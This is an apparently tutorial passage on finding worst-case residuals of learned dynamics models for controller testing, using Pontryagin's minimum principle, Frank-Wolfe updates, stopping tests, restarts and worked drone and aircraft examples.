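The bracket measures how −J responds to a small change in the input u_t. Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma study optimal feedback rules, for which the bracket is zero. A controller under test was usually designed for the nominal or fitted model, so its inputs are generally not optimal against the worst residual and the terms remain.

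### The Hamiltonian condition

Suppose that the sequence W₀, …, W_{H−1} attains the highest possible cost. Now change the weights at step t alone, moving them a small fraction ε of the way towards any other allowed matrix W. The new weights still lie in the plausible set, because an ellipsoid contains the straight line between any two of its points. The next state moves by ε(W − W_t)φ_π(x_t), and the costate converts this into a change in −J of

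ε p_{t+1}ᵀ (W − W_t) φ_π(x_t),

plus terms of order ε². The original sequence already gives the lowest −J, so this change cannot be negative. Therefore

p_{t+1}ᵀ W_t φ_π(x_t) ≤ p_{t+1}ᵀ W φ_π(x_t) for every allowed W.

Control theorists usually express this through the Hamiltonian, written ℋ here to distinguish it from the horizon H:

ℋ(x, p, W) = −c_π(x) + pᵀ [h_π(x) + W φ_π(x)].

Only the last term contains W, so the inequality means that W_t minimises ℋ(x_t, p_{t+1}, W) over the plausible set. The costate recursion is p_t = ∇ₓℋ(x_t, p_{t+1}, W_t), with the weights held fixed in the gradient. Together with the closed-loop equation, these are the conditions of Pontryagin's minimum principle for this problem.

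### The worst residual at each step

The part of the Hamiltonian that depends on the weights is a sum over the components of the state, so the adversary can minimise each term separately. For component j, let φ be φ_π(x_t), p_j be component j of p_{t+1}, and w be row j of W. The adversary chooses w in the ellipsoid to minimise p_j wᵀφ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for the confidence band, wᵀφ ranges from μ_j − βσ to μ_j + βσ, where μ_j = ŵ_jᵀφ is the fitted residual, and the weights ŵ_j ± βΣφ/σ reach the two ends. The product p_j wᵀφ is lowest at the bottom of the band if p_j is positive and at the top if it is negative. The minimising weights are therefore

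w = ŵ_j − β sgn(p_j) Σφ/σ,

where sgn(p_j) is 1 for a positive p_j and −1 for a negative one. They produce the residual

wᵀφ = μ_j − sgn(p_j) βσ.

Whenever p_j is not zero, component j of the worst residual lies on the edge of the confidence band. It is at the top if increasing component j of the next state would raise the later cost, and at the bottom if the increase would lower that cost. When p_j changes sign, the residual component jumps from one edge to the other, which is called bang-bang control. With two state components, 100 weights for each and 40 time steps, the adversary has 8,000 numbers to choose, but the condition reduces them to 80 signs.

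The earlier example of a drone moving along a line without feedback can now be solved by hand. The state consists of position and velocity, and the residual can change the velocity by at most 0.005 m/s in each 0.05-second step. The cost is the drone's position after 40 steps, so the adversary tries to push the drone as far forward as possible. At the end, the costate is −1 for position and 0 for velocity. Going backwards, the position component stays at −1 and the velocity component falls by 0.05 at each step, reaching −1.95 at step 1. This matches the 1.95 metres that an extra 1 m/s at step 1 would add over the remaining 1.95 seconds. The velocity component is negative at every step except the last, where it is zero, so a residual of +0.005 m/s at every step is the worst case. This is the acceleration error from the earlier example that never changes sign and causes a drift of 19.5 centimetres.

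The quantity β|p_j|σ estimates how much cost the adversary adds through component j at that step, compared with the fitted residual. In the drone example it is 1.95 × 0.005 = 0.00975 metres at the first step and zero at the last. An engineer can plot it over time to see which steps contribute most to a bad trajectory. Because the costate measures how sensitive the later cost is to the state, a narrow band where the costate is large can contribute more than a wide band where it is small.

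The costate also takes account of how the width of the band varies from place to place. Differentiating wᵀφ with the minimising weights held fixed gives

wᵀ ∂φ = ∂μ_j − sgn(p_j) β ∂σ,

which is the derivative of the band's edge. If a small change in the state would take the drone somewhere with less data, where σ is larger, this term includes the extra harm that the adversary could do there.

The formula Agudelo-España and colleagues printed in 2022 omits the factor β, although their ellipsoid has radius β. With their choice of β = 2, the formula gives a residual only halfway between the fitted one and the edge of the band. In the two-weight example, the adversary would reach ±1.41 at v = −1 instead of ±2.83. The formula in the 2021 preprint needs no such factor because the ellipsoid there has radius 1. To use it with a chi-squared radius, the engineer must first multiply Σ by the chi-squared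 quantile; otherwise, the deviation for 100 weights at 95 per cent would be about 11 times too small.

### Keeping the nominal model in the costate equation

Both the 2021 preprint and the 2022 paper define the Hamiltonian as −c + pᵀWφ, without the nominal model h. Agudelo-España and colleagues explain that they omit h for simplicity because it does not depend on W. The omission does not affect the minimisation, since pᵀh_π(x) is the same for all weights. But the costate recursion differentiates the Hamiltonian with respect to the state, on which h depends, so omitting h changes the recursion.

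In the drone example, the nominal model h carries velocity forward from one step to the next and turns it into a change of position. Suppose the search starts from a fitted residual of zero everywhere. If the Jacobian A_t left out h, it would be a matrix of zeros, and the costate would be zero at every step before the last. At the last step, the costate's velocity component is zero anyway. The adversary would therefore not push, and the search would report a drift of 0 instead of 19.5 centimetres.

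The mistake is harder to notice when every step has its own cost, because the costate is then −∇c_π(x_t) instead of zero. This costate reflects the cost of only a single state, so the adversary misses any plan in which an early push raises later costs. The same omission would affect the published experiments, where the nominal model is h(x) = x and its Jacobian is the identity matrix.

The printed algorithms also omit h from the forward simulation, and an implementation has to restore it in both places. Automatic differentiation software, which applies the chain rule to a program line by line, computes the correct costates as long as the simulated step includes h, the residual and the controller.

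### Comparison with first-order conditions

In the 2022 paper, Agudelo-España and colleagues remark that these conditions are stronger than typical first-order ones because the weights must minimise the Hamiltonian globally. A first-order condition uses only the gradient of the objective. For the minimum of −J over a convex set, it requires that no small move towards another point of the set lowers −J to first order:

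⟨∇_{W_t}(−J), W − W_t⟩ ≥ 0 for every allowed W,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The gradient is the outer product p_{t+1}φ_π(x_t)ᵀ, so the inequality becomes

p_{t+1}ᵀ (W − W_t) φ_π(x_t) ≥ 0,

which is exactly the Hamiltonian condition. For random features, then, the two conditions coincide. The Hamiltonian is linear in the weights, and a linear function on a convex set has no local minimum that is not also global.

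The remark holds if the comparison is with the simpler condition ∇J = 0, which applies only when the best choice lies in the interior of the set. The gradient is usually not zero at the edge of the confidence band, but the usual first-order condition for a constrained problem already allows for this. *Non-linear programming and the maximum principle for discrete time optimal control problems* (Magnanti, 1975) proves a general discrete-time maximum principle from results in ordinary constrained optimisation.

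Pontryagin's conditions are also stronger than first-order conditions in other settings. *Maximum Principle Based Algorithms for Deep Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about neural networks trained in continuous time. The paper maximises the Hamiltonian rather than minimising it, and notes that the difference between the two sets of conditions matters most when the Hamiltonian is not concave. In *Pontryagin Maximum Principle for finite dimensional nonlinear optimal control problems* (Bourdin and Trélat, 2013), the first-order inequality implies the global condition when the Hamiltonian is concave, which includes the linear case, and the set of choices is convex.

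The two conditions can differ when the residual is a neural network with uncertain weights inside its nonlinear layers. Take a network with one hidden unit and a one-dimensional state,

f(x) = θ₁ tanh(θ₂x),

and let both weights range between −1 and 1. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, the derivatives of f with respect to both weights are zero, so the first-order condition holds whatever the costate is. The Hamiltonian condition rejects this point whenever x and the costate are not zero, because θ₁ = 1 or −1 with θ₂ = 1 gives a lower value. In this case Pontryagin's principle does rule out a poor candidate that a gradient test would accept.

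### The convexity requirement

In discrete time, an optimum need not minimise the Hamiltonian globally unless the problem meets a convexity condition. Bourdin and Trélat describe a widely used version called directional convexity. It requires that, for any two allowed choices and any weighting of them, some allowed choice leads to the weighted average of their next states, at a stage cost no higher than the weighted average of their stage costs.

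The random-feature model meets this condition. Averaging two weight matrices exactly averages the next states they produce, and the stage cost c_π(x_t) does not depend on the weights at step t. From a given state, the possible next states form a box with centre h_π(x_t) + μ and a half-width of βσ in each direction. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Maximum principle* entry, the discrete principle holds for systems of the form x⁺ = g(x) + B(x)u with a convex set of inputs u. The residual model has this form when the weights are treated as u.

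A two-step example from Bourdin and Trélat shows how the principle can fail. The state starts at 0, and the control u chosen at each step, between 0 and 1, becomes the next state. The stage cost is 2x² − u², so the total over the two steps is u₀² − u₁², which is smallest when u₀ = 0 and u₁ = 1. With these choices the state after the first step is 0, where the slope of 2x² is zero, so the costate is zero and the first Hamiltonian reduces to −u². Its minimum is at u = 1, although the best first choice is 0. The costate measures only the slope of the later cost, and here the increase in later cost from choosing 1 comes entirely from the curvature.

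*An Optimal Control Approach to Deep Learning* (Li and Hao, 2018) states the principle informally and requires the set of possible next states and the set of possible stage costs each to be convex. Both sets are intervals in the two-step example, yet the principle still fails, so this condition is too weak when the stage cost depends on the choice. The residual adversary's choice does not affect the stage cost, so only the convexity of the set of next states matters.

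Li and Hao also point out that the function itself need not be convex. For example, the values of θ³ sin(x) over all real θ form a convex set for each x. If θ can only be −1 or 1, the values of θx do not form a convex set when x is not zero, because there are only two of them.

An adversary who must pick one network from an ensemble at each step has the same difficulty. Suppose one network predicts that a drone will end up 1 metre along its path and another predicts 3 metres. A tree stands at 1.8 metres, and the cost rises as the drone gets closer to it. The worse outcome is 1 metre, which is 0.8 metres from the tree. But at 1 metre, moving forward increases the cost, so the Hamiltonian is lower for the network that predicts 3 metres, and the true worst case fails the condition. Allowing the adversary to use any weighted average of the two predictions removes the problem but makes the plausible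 set larger.

If a network is nonlinear in its uncertain weights and several components of the state share those weights, the set of next states may be curved. The true worst case might then fail the Hamiltonian condition. The first-order inequality is the safer test because it remains valid if the set of weights is convex.

The continuous-time principle does not need this requirement, because fast switching between two choices has nearly the same effect as their average. *Maximum principle for discrete time mean-field stochastic optimal control problems* (2022) credits Butkovski with first showing that the continuous-time result does not carry over directly to discrete time, and Holtzman and Halkin with extending the discrete principle through directional convexity. *The Discrete-Time Geometric Maximum Principle* (2017) notes that some of the early literature on the discrete principle was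 mathematically incorrect.

### Why the conditions are not sufficient

Every worst-case sequence of weights satisfies the conditions, but other sequences can satisfy them too. In the following one-step example, three candidates satisfy them. Suppose that the nominal model predicts that a drone will be 0.2 metres to the right of its path, the residual f can shift the predicted position by up to 1 metre either way, and the cost is the squared distance from the path. The next state is x₁ = 0.2 + f, and the costate is p₁ = −2x₁.

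| Residual f | Next state x₁ | Costate p₁ | Cost | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −2.4 | 1.44 | The worst case |
| −1 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 | A local maximum |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The best case |

In the first two rows, the residual is at the edge that the sign of the costate requires. In the third, the costate is zero, so any residual satisfies the condition. A search could therefore stop at a cost less than half the true maximum, or even at the lowest possible cost.

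Domínguez Corella and Hernández-Lerma prove that the conditions are sufficient for a maximum if the set of choices is convex and the total objective is concave. The adversary maximises J, so J would have to be concave in the weights at all time steps together. Squared-distance costs tend to be convex, even when the dynamics are linear, and a convex function can have many separate maxima at the corners of its domain. J is concave for the drone whose cost is its final position, because its dynamics and cost are both linear and a linear function is concave as well as convex. The 19.5 centimetres found for that drone is therefore the true maximum.

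### Where a costate component is zero

If a component of p_{t+1} is zero, the Hamiltonian does not depend on the corresponding weights, so the condition does not restrict them. Li and Hao call a problem singular when the Hamiltonian is constant over all choices. When the component is zero, the 2021 closed-form solution becomes 0/0, and the 2022 one returns the fitted weights if sgn(0) is taken as 0.

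How a zero affects the result depends on its cause. In the drone example, the velocity component is zero at the last step because a change in the final velocity cannot affect the final position, so the adversary may pick any residual there without changing the cost.

A zero can also occur because the remaining cost is flat at the current state, as in the third row of the table. For example, if a drone follows its intended path exactly under the fitted model and the cost is the squared distance from that path, every costate is zero. A search that starts from the fitted weights, as the published one does, then never leaves them. The engineer can detect this by simulating the trajectory twice, once with the residual shifted slightly up and once with it shifted slightly down. If the cost rises in either case, the flat point is not a maximum.

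Finally, the true worst case may have a zero costate. If the tree is at 1.8 metres and the residual can place the drone anywhere between 1 and 3 metres, the worst residual places it at 1.8 metres and lies inside the band. A residual at either edge would make the drone miss the tree. When the cost peaks at a particular state, such as the position of an obstacle, interior residuals therefore have to be checked as well as the two edges.

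## Running the search and knowing when to stop

The conditions of Pontryagin's principle are circular because the worst-case weights depend on the costates, the costates on the trajectory, and the trajectory on the weights. Agudelo-España and colleagues solve them with the method of successive approximations, which starts from a guess for the weights and improves it repeatedly. Each round begins with a forward-backward pass, in which the engineer simulates the trajectory and then computes the costates backwards. The engineer then updates the weights.

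### The algorithm

Before the search, the engineer fixes the starting state, the controller, the horizon H, the plausible set and a maximum number of passes E. A counter e starts at 0 and increases by one after each pass.

1. Set the weights W_t at every step to the fitted weights, so that the first trajectory is the one the fitted model predicts.
2. Simulate the closed loop from x₀ to x_H, including the nominal model, and store the states. Record the cost J, and save the weights if this cost is the highest so far.
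3. Start from p_H = −∇c_π(x_H) and compute the costates backwards to p₁.
4. For every step t and state component j, compute the target weights w* = ŵ_j − β sgn(p_j) Σφ/σ, which put the residual on the edge of its confidence band.
5. Move the weights at every step a fraction γ_e of the way to their targets: W_t ← W_t + γ_e (W_t* − W_t).
6. Go back to 2 until the weights pass a stopping test or the search has made E passes. Then simulate once more and return the weights with the highest recorded cost.

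A full update has γ_e = 1, and a partial update has a smaller value. The algorithm in Agudelo-España and colleagues' paper ends with an update and returns the newest weights. Saving the weights that gave the highest cost is safer because the cost can fall from one pass to the next.

The product Σφ takes more computation than any other part of the update, with m² multiplications for m features. All components of the state can share this product if they share Σ. With 40 steps and 100 features, the products take 400,000 multiplications per pass. With 1,000 features they take 40 million, which is one reason to compress the features.

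Automatic differentiation can supply the backward part. The engineer adds a shift s_t to each simulated state,

x_{t+1} = h_π(x_t) + W_t φ_π(x_t) + s_t,

sets every s_t to zero, and has the software differentiate −J with respect to the shifts. A shift s_t changes x_{t+1} directly, so this derivative is the costate p_{t+1}. Agudelo-España and colleagues point out that the backward computation costs about as much as the forward simulation, up to a constant factor. Changing one weight at a time instead would need 8,001 simulations per pass for the earlier example with 8,000 weights.

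### A two-step example by hand

Consider a plant with a one-dimensional state,

x⁺ = x + u + w₁ + w₂x,

where x + u is the nominal model and w₁ + w₂x is the residual. The controller is u = −1.5x, so the closed loop is

x⁺ = −0.5x + w₁ + w₂x.

The system starts at x₀ = 1. The fitted weights are zero, and the plausible weights are those with ‖w‖ ≤ 0.2. The cost is the state after two steps, J = x₂, which the adversary maximises. The features are φ = (1, x), so the residual at x can lie anywhere between −0.2√(1 + x²) and 0.2√(1 + x²).

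Without a residual, x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.25. The backward computation starts at p₂ = −1. The Jacobian at x₁ is −0.5, which means that raising x₁ by a small amount lowers x₂ by half that amount. Since the costate is minus the sensitivity of the cost, p₁ = 0.5. The adversary should therefore push the state down in the first step and up in the second:

- At x₀ = 1, the target weights are −0.2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−0.141, −0.141), and the residual is −0.283.
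- At x₁ = −0.5, the target weights are 0.2 × (1, −0.5)/√1.25 = (0.179, −0.089), and the residual is 0.224.

After a full update, the new simulation gives x₁ = −0.783 and x₂ = 0.640. The second pair of weights is slightly out of date because the adversary chose it for x₁ = −0.5. The next pass corrects it to 0.2 × (1, −0.783)/1.270 = (0.157, −0.123), which raises x₂ to 0.645. A third pass returns the same weights, so the search has converged.

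| Simulation | Weights at step 0 | Residual at step 0 | x₁ | Weights at step 1 | Residual at step 1 | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.500 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.250 |
| After one update | (−0.141, −0.141) | −0.283 | −0.783 | (0.179, −0.089) | 0.249 | 0.640 |
| After two updates | (−0.141, −0.141) | −0.283 | −0.783 | (0.157, −0.123) | 0.254 | 0.645 |

In this example, 0.645 is provably the true maximum for a per-step adversary. The costate at x₁ is p₁ = 0.5 − w₂, where w₂ is the second weight at step 1. For all plausible weights, p₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the best first push is always downwards. That determines x₁, which determines the best weights for the second step. The worst case must satisfy Pontryagin's conditions, and only this pair of choices does. The two steps use different weights, so a fixed-residual adversary cannot reach 0.645.

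### Why full updates can diverge

Full updates worked in the two-step example because no costate changed sign. They fail in the earlier example of the tree at 1.8 metres, where the residual can place the drone anywhere between 1 and 3 metres and the adversary tries to bring it close to the tree. Suppose the fitted model places the drone at 2 metres. The sign of the costate then means the drone should move back, and a full update moves it to 1 metre. There the sign is reversed, so the next update moves the drone to 3 metres. The search alternates between 1 and 3 metres forever, and both are farther from the tree than the starting guess.

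On a long trajectory, the search also updates every step at once, using costates from the old trajectory. A change at the first step moves all later states, so the weights chosen for the old states may not suit the new ones. For neural networks trained in continuous time, Li and colleagues bound the change in cost by the improvement predicted from the Hamiltonian plus two error terms. One grows with the square of the change in the system's motion, and the other with the square of the change in the Hamiltonian's gradient with respect to the state. Full updates diverge when these errors outgrow the predicted improvement.

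This bound also explains why partial updates help. If the residual is linear in its weights, moving the weights a fraction γ of the way to their new values multiplies the predicted improvement by γ but the errors by γ². With γ = 0.1, the predicted improvement falls to a tenth and the errors fall to a hundredth. A small enough γ therefore always raises the adversary's cost, unless the predicted improvement is zero.

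Li and colleagues instead add the two squared errors to the Hamiltonian as penalties. They prove, only in continuous time, that the method converges if the penalties are large enough. The penalties would make the objective of each small search over the ellipsoid quadratic in the weights, so the exact formula for the target would no longer apply. In their tests on handwritten digits, the penalised method made good progress per iteration but took more computing time than ordinary gradient methods.

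Smith and Bullo (2022) prove in *Contractivity of the Method of Successive Approximations for Optimal Control* that full updates converge from any starting guess if the horizon is short enough or the system is strongly contracting, meaning that trajectories that start apart approach each other exponentially under the same inputs. The theorem requires the best choice at each step to vary continuously with the costate and at a limited rate. The worst residual jumps from one edge of its band to the other when a costate changes sign, so the theorem does not apply directly. It still suggests that full updates are less risky for short horizons and very stable loops.

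### Partial updates and the Frank-Wolfe method

The Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, minimises a smooth function over a convex set. Each step approximates the function linearly at the current point, finds the point of the set where this approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there.

To apply the method to the worst-case problem, let the function be −J and the variables be the weights at all H steps together. With the gradient of −J derived earlier, the part of the linear approximation that depends on the weights is

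p₁ᵀ W₀ φ_π(x₀) + p₂ᵀ W₁ φ_π(x₁) + … + p_Hᵀ W_{H−1} φ_π(x_{H−1}).

Each term contains the weights of only one step, and a per-step adversary may choose each step's weights independently, so minimising the sum means minimising each term separately. The expression p_{t+1}ᵀ W_t φ_π(x_t) is the part of the Hamiltonian that depends on the weights. The Frank-Wolfe target is therefore the same as the target from Pontryagin's principle, and the algorithm's partial update is a Frank-Wolfe step. Agudelo-España and colleagues prove this equivalence and note that γ = 1 recovers the full update.

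The equivalence holds only if the residual is linear in its weights. The two targets can differ for a neural network with uncertain weights in its inner layers, and so can the first-order and Hamiltonian conditions.

Frank-Wolfe steps also keep the weights plausible, because the new weights lie between two points in the ellipsoid. An ordinary gradient step can leave the ellipsoid, and the weights must then be projected back onto it. Li and colleagues show that replacing the optimisation of the Hamiltonian with a small gradient step gives gradient descent with back-propagation, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent and the Frank-Wolfe method therefore both replace the same full update with a smaller one.

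### Choosing the step size

Agudelo-España and colleagues compared three step-size schedules on a two-dimensional system that they call the source spiral,

x⁺ = Ax + cos(Bx + c).

The system's trajectories spiral outwards, and the cost is the sum of squared distances from the origin. One model was fitted to three trajectories of 50 steps and another to 200. The standard Frank-Wolfe schedule, γ_e = 2/(e + 2), reached the highest cost. The constant step 1/E reached a lower cost, and full updates diverged. The standard schedule also did best in a similar experiment in the 2021 preprint.

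The worst residual lies on the edge of its band whenever its costate is not zero, but a search that starts from the fitted weights and uses the constant step 1/E cannot reach the edge, whatever the system. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − γ of the previous weights, so after 50 updates of size 1/50 the starting guess still has a share of (49/50)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. The residual can therefore be at most 64 per cent of the way from the centre of its band to the edge. Raising E does not help, because the steps shrink in proportion and the starting guess keeps a share close to 37 per cent.

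The standard schedule avoids this problem because its first step is a full update, which discards the starting weights. Later steps average all the targets so far, with newer targets counting more. After n updates, the kth target has a share of 2k/(n(n + 1)), so after 50 updates the latest 25 targets make up about three quarters of the average. If the targets keep alternating between two extremes, the average settles between them. In the tree example, the drone's position goes from 2 to 1, 2.33, 1.67, 2.2 and then 1.8 metres, where the tree stands.

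| Schedule | Source spiral | Two-step example, x₂ after 50 updates | Share of the starting guess after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/(e + 2) | Highest cost | 0.645 | 0 |
| 1 | Diverged | 0.645 | 0 |
| 1/E, with E = 50 | Lower cost than 2/(e + 2) | 0.49 | 36% |

*The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (2023), a short introduction to the method, proves convergence on non-convex problems such as this one for another constant step, 1/√(T + 1), where T is the number of iterations. As T grows, this step leads to a point that meets the first-order conditions. For 50 updates, the step is about 0.14, and the starting guess makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the final average.

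The engineer can also choose the step by trial. The search first simulates a full update. If the cost has not risen, it halves the step and tries again. In the tree example, a full step and a half step both take the drone farther from the tree, but a quarter step places it at 1.75 metres, 5 centimetres from the tree. Each trial needs one forward simulation and no new costates. *Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (2018) develops more refined rules of this kind and proves that they also converge to a first-order point on non-convex problems.

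### The Frank-Wolfe gap as a stopping test

The Frank-Wolfe gap is the increase in cost that the linear approximation predicts for a full update. In the notation used here, it is the sum over all steps t and components j of

β|p_j|σ + p_j (w_jᵀφ − μ_j),

where p_j is component j of p_{t+1}. The first part is the earlier estimate of what the adversary gains at the edge of the band. The second part is negative when the current weights already achieve some of that gain. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the weights satisfy the Hamiltonian condition at every step. It needs no extra simulation because the algorithm has already computed everything in the formula.

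The gap has the same units as the cost, so a threshold is easy to set. An engineer might stop when the gap is below 1 per cent of the increase in cost found so far. In the two-step example, the gap is 0.365 for the fitted weights, 0.005 after one update and zero after two.

A small gap does not show that the search has found the highest cost. The gap would be an upper bound on the remaining increase if J were concave in the weights, but J generally is not. Even in the two-step example, the starting gap is 0.365, but the cost can still rise by 0.395. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), a survey of Frank-Wolfe methods, describes the gap in non-convex problems as a local property that is zero at every local optimum and generally unrelated to the distance from the global optimum.

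A simpler but less reliable test is to stop when the weights barely change. A shrinking schedule makes the changes small however far the search is from a solution. Under the schedule 2/(e + 2), the 50th update moves the weights only 4 per cent of the way to their targets.

The other is to stop when the cost barely rises, which can end a slow search too early. In *An Efficient Algorithm to Compute Norms for Finite Horizon, Linear Time-Varying Systems*, Buch, Arcak and Seiler (2020) used forward and backward simulations to find the disturbance that a linear system amplifies most. On a small system, this method found an amplification of 7.159 in four iterations. They then added a separate copy of the system that amplified disturbances 95 per cent as much. This did not change the maximum, but the search stopped at 7.130 after 14 iterations because it was slow to separate the best disturbance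 from one nearly as good.

Reaching a small gap can take many passes. *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (Lacoste-Julien, 2016) proves that the smallest gap found so far shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of passes. A gap ten times smaller may thus take 100 times as many passes, although many problems converge much faster than this guarantee. The proof also assumes that the gradient of J changes at a limited rate, which may not hold if the controller clips its commands at the motors' limits.

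### Restarts and other checks for local optima

Once the gap is small, the engineer should check whether a different starting guess leads to a higher cost. In the earlier one-step example, where the residual could shift a drone by up to 1 metre either way, the search ends at the true maximum of 1.44 if the starting residual is above −0.2, and at a local maximum of 0.64 if it is below. If the engineer picks the starting residual at random between −1 and 1, the search finds the true maximum 60 per cent of the time, and the chance that three independent starts all miss it is 6.4 per cent.

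If one start in ten leads to the highest peak, 29 random starts have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The engineer usually doesn't know this fraction, so agreement among many restarts is reassuring but does not prove that the search has found the global maximum.

The starts also need to differ enough to produce different trajectories. If the engineer draws the weights uniformly from a 100-dimensional ellipsoid, the residual usually stays near the centre of its band, and the search may choose the same first targets every time. Choosing the top or bottom edge of the band at random for each step and component works better. Using the same edge for several steps in a row gives a steady push, which can move the trajectory farther.

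The engineer can also check the search by changing the horizon. If no stage cost is negative, the worst-case cost cannot fall when the horizon grows, because the adversary can reuse the old weights and the extra steps can only add cost. If a search over 41 steps returns a lower cost than a search over 40, the 41-step search has missed the maximum. The engineer can restart it from the 40-step weights, with any plausible weights for the last step. The worst-case cost also cannot fall as β increases, because a larger plausible set contains all the residuals of a smaller one.

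The engineer can also test a trajectory by running a new search over its last ten steps, starting from the state where they begin. For a per-step adversary, the last ten steps of a worst-case trajectory must be the highest-cost continuation from that state. If the new search finds a higher-cost ending, using its weights for those steps raises the total cost by the same amount. The shorter problem is often easier, in line with Smith and Bullo's result for short horizons.

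### Earlier searches in flight control

The method of successive approximations dates back to at least 1968, when an analysis cited by Li and colleagues showed that it converges for a restricted class of linear systems with quadratic costs. Recent papers differ on who proposed it. *Pontryagin's Principle Based Algorithms for Optimal Control Problems of Parabolic Equation* (2025) credits Chernousko and Lyubushin, whose article on the method appeared in 1982. *Global Convergence of Successive Approximations for Non-convex Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2022) credits Krylov and colleagues.

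Control engineers also arrived at a forward-backward search from the theory of linear systems. In that theory, the structured singular value, or μ, measures how vulnerable a system is to uncertainty in its components. Packard, Fan and Doyle (1988), in *A power method for the structured singular value*, gave an iteration that produces a lower bound on μ when it converges. They proved that μ is an equilibrium of the iteration, but there are generally many others, so they suggested heuristics to help it converge.

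Jorge Tierno, Richard Murray and John Doyle developed a similar algorithm for nonlinear control systems in *An efficient algorithm for performance analysis of nonlinear control systems* (1995). A technical report from the same year, *Numerically Efficient Robustness Analysis of Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems*, extends the algorithm to systems that follow a prescribed trajectory and applies it to two flight control examples. The uncertainty can include noise, unknown parameters and unmodelled dynamics.

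Each iteration simulates the system forwards in time and the costate equation backwards. The algorithm then fully updates the noise, using the costates to set its shape and a fixed energy limit to set its size. Each unknown parameter is scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The algorithm moves it by an amount equal to its gradient and sets any value that leaves this range to the nearest limit. The parameters stay constant over the trajectory, unlike the weights of a per-step adversary.

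In *A computational approach to nonlinear system analysis*, Tierno (1996) acknowledges that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and judges it by simulations of real systems, where it did better than other available optimisation methods. One successful application was to a ducted fan, an experimental rig at the California Institute of Technology.

A second success involved an F-16 fighter. In *A New Approach to Aircraft Robust Performance Analysis*, Gregory and Tierno used a simulation with 13 states, seven uncertain parameters and wind gusts of up to 50 feet per second. The aircraft had to climb while making a steady 4.5 g turn. The algorithm searched for the parameters and gusts that caused the largest combined error in altitude and turning radius. For comparison, Gregory and Tierno ran 1,280 simulations with random gusts, ten for each combination of extreme parameter values.

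The algorithm found a larger error than any of the random simulations and took at most a quarter of the time. The random simulations included the parameter combination that the algorithm chose, so its advantage came from finding a sequence of gusts that was worse for the aircraft than random turbulence within the same limits. Gregory and Tierno stress that both methods give only a lower bound on the worst case, so a worse combination may exist.

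In 1999, Matthijs Ledegang applied the algorithm to a control law for another aircraft, the Cessna Citation, and reported very slow convergence. In *Nonlinear Robust Performance Analysis of an Aeroelastic System*, Kim, Bates and Postlethwaite (2005) attribute this to the parameter update, which always moves by exactly the gradient. Such steps can make slow progress along a long, gentle slope. The researchers replaced this update with a line search that starts with a full gradient step and halves it until the step does not lower the cost.

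Kim and colleagues tested the change on a simulated wing section that can pitch and move up and down, with a controller that moves a flap. Seven parameters were uncertain, including the airspeed and the stiffness of the wing's support. The cost combined the squared angle of attack and its squared rate of change over five seconds. They started the modified algorithm from 100 random guesses and compared it with simulating all 128 combinations of extreme parameter values. They also compared it with sequential quadratic programming, a general optimisation method, using gradients estimated by small changes to each parameter.

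| Method | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost | Average cost evaluations per start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All extreme combinations | 1.46 | 3.51 | 9.334 | 128 in total |
| Forward-backward search with line search | 2.06 | 8.40 | 9.369 | 340 |
| Sequential quadratic programming | 1.90 | 8.67 | 9.391 | 222 |

The three highest costs differed by less than 1 per cent, but some starts ended at less than a quarter of the maximum, so a single run can greatly underestimate the worst case. Two of the worst-case parameters lay between their limits, so simulating only the extreme values could not have found this case. With the worst-case parameters, the controller no longer stopped the wing from oscillating.

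Kim and colleagues report that the line search greatly improved convergence, though they did not repeat the Citation analysis. They attribute the remaining weakness to numerical errors in the backward simulation, which made some gradients point in the wrong direction. Estimating gradients by changing each parameter slightly avoids this problem and takes little computation for seven parameters, but it would be impractical for thousands of residual weights.

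Automatic differentiation avoids most of this error because it differentiates the discrete simulation steps that produced the cost instead of solving a separate continuous-time equation. The engineer can still test the gradients by shifting one simulated state slightly, rerunning the rest of the trajectory, and comparing the change in −J with the costate times the shift. If the two disagree for several small shifts, the code probably has an error, such as a missing derivative of the nominal model or controller.

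## Comparing the search with random sampling

An engineer can look for a bad case without computing costates, by drawing plausible residuals at random, simulating each one and keeping the highest cost. Agudelo-España and colleagues (2022) compared random sampling with the search on three small simulated systems. The search found much wider ranges of cost from far fewer simulations.

### The three systems

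The source spiral is the system x⁺ = Ax + cos(Bx + c) from the step-size experiments, where A is fixed and B and c are drawn at random.

The Van der Pol oscillator follows the equations

ẋ₁ = (1 − x₂²)x₁ − x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁,

where a dot means the rate of change. Small motions grow and large ones shrink, so the system settles into a steady cycle.

The damped pendulum has length, mass and friction coefficient all equal to 1. Its angle θ and angular velocity ω follow

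θ̇ = ω, ω̇ = −9.81 sin θ − ω.

The learned model describes the pendulum's state by cos θ, sin θ and ω.

None of these systems has a controller. The nominal model is h(x) = x, which predicts that the state does not change, so the residual has to supply all of the motion. The training data consist of rollouts, which are trajectories recorded from random starting states.

| | Source spiral | Van der Pol oscillator | Damped pendulum |
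|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of each step | x₁² + x₂² | x₁² + x₂² | sin²θ − cos θ + 0.1ω² |
| Small training set | 3 rollouts of 50 steps | 2 rollouts of 70 steps | 13 rollouts of 10 steps |
| Large training set | 200 rollouts of 50 steps | 5 rollouts of 70 steps | 19 rollouts of 10 steps |
| Total costs marked on the plot's axis | 136 to 144 | 19.5 to 22 | 12 to 22 |

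Agudelo-España and colleagues say the pendulum's cost encourages it to stay upright. But in the equations as printed, the cost is lowest at θ = 0 and ω = 0, where the pendulum hangs at rest.

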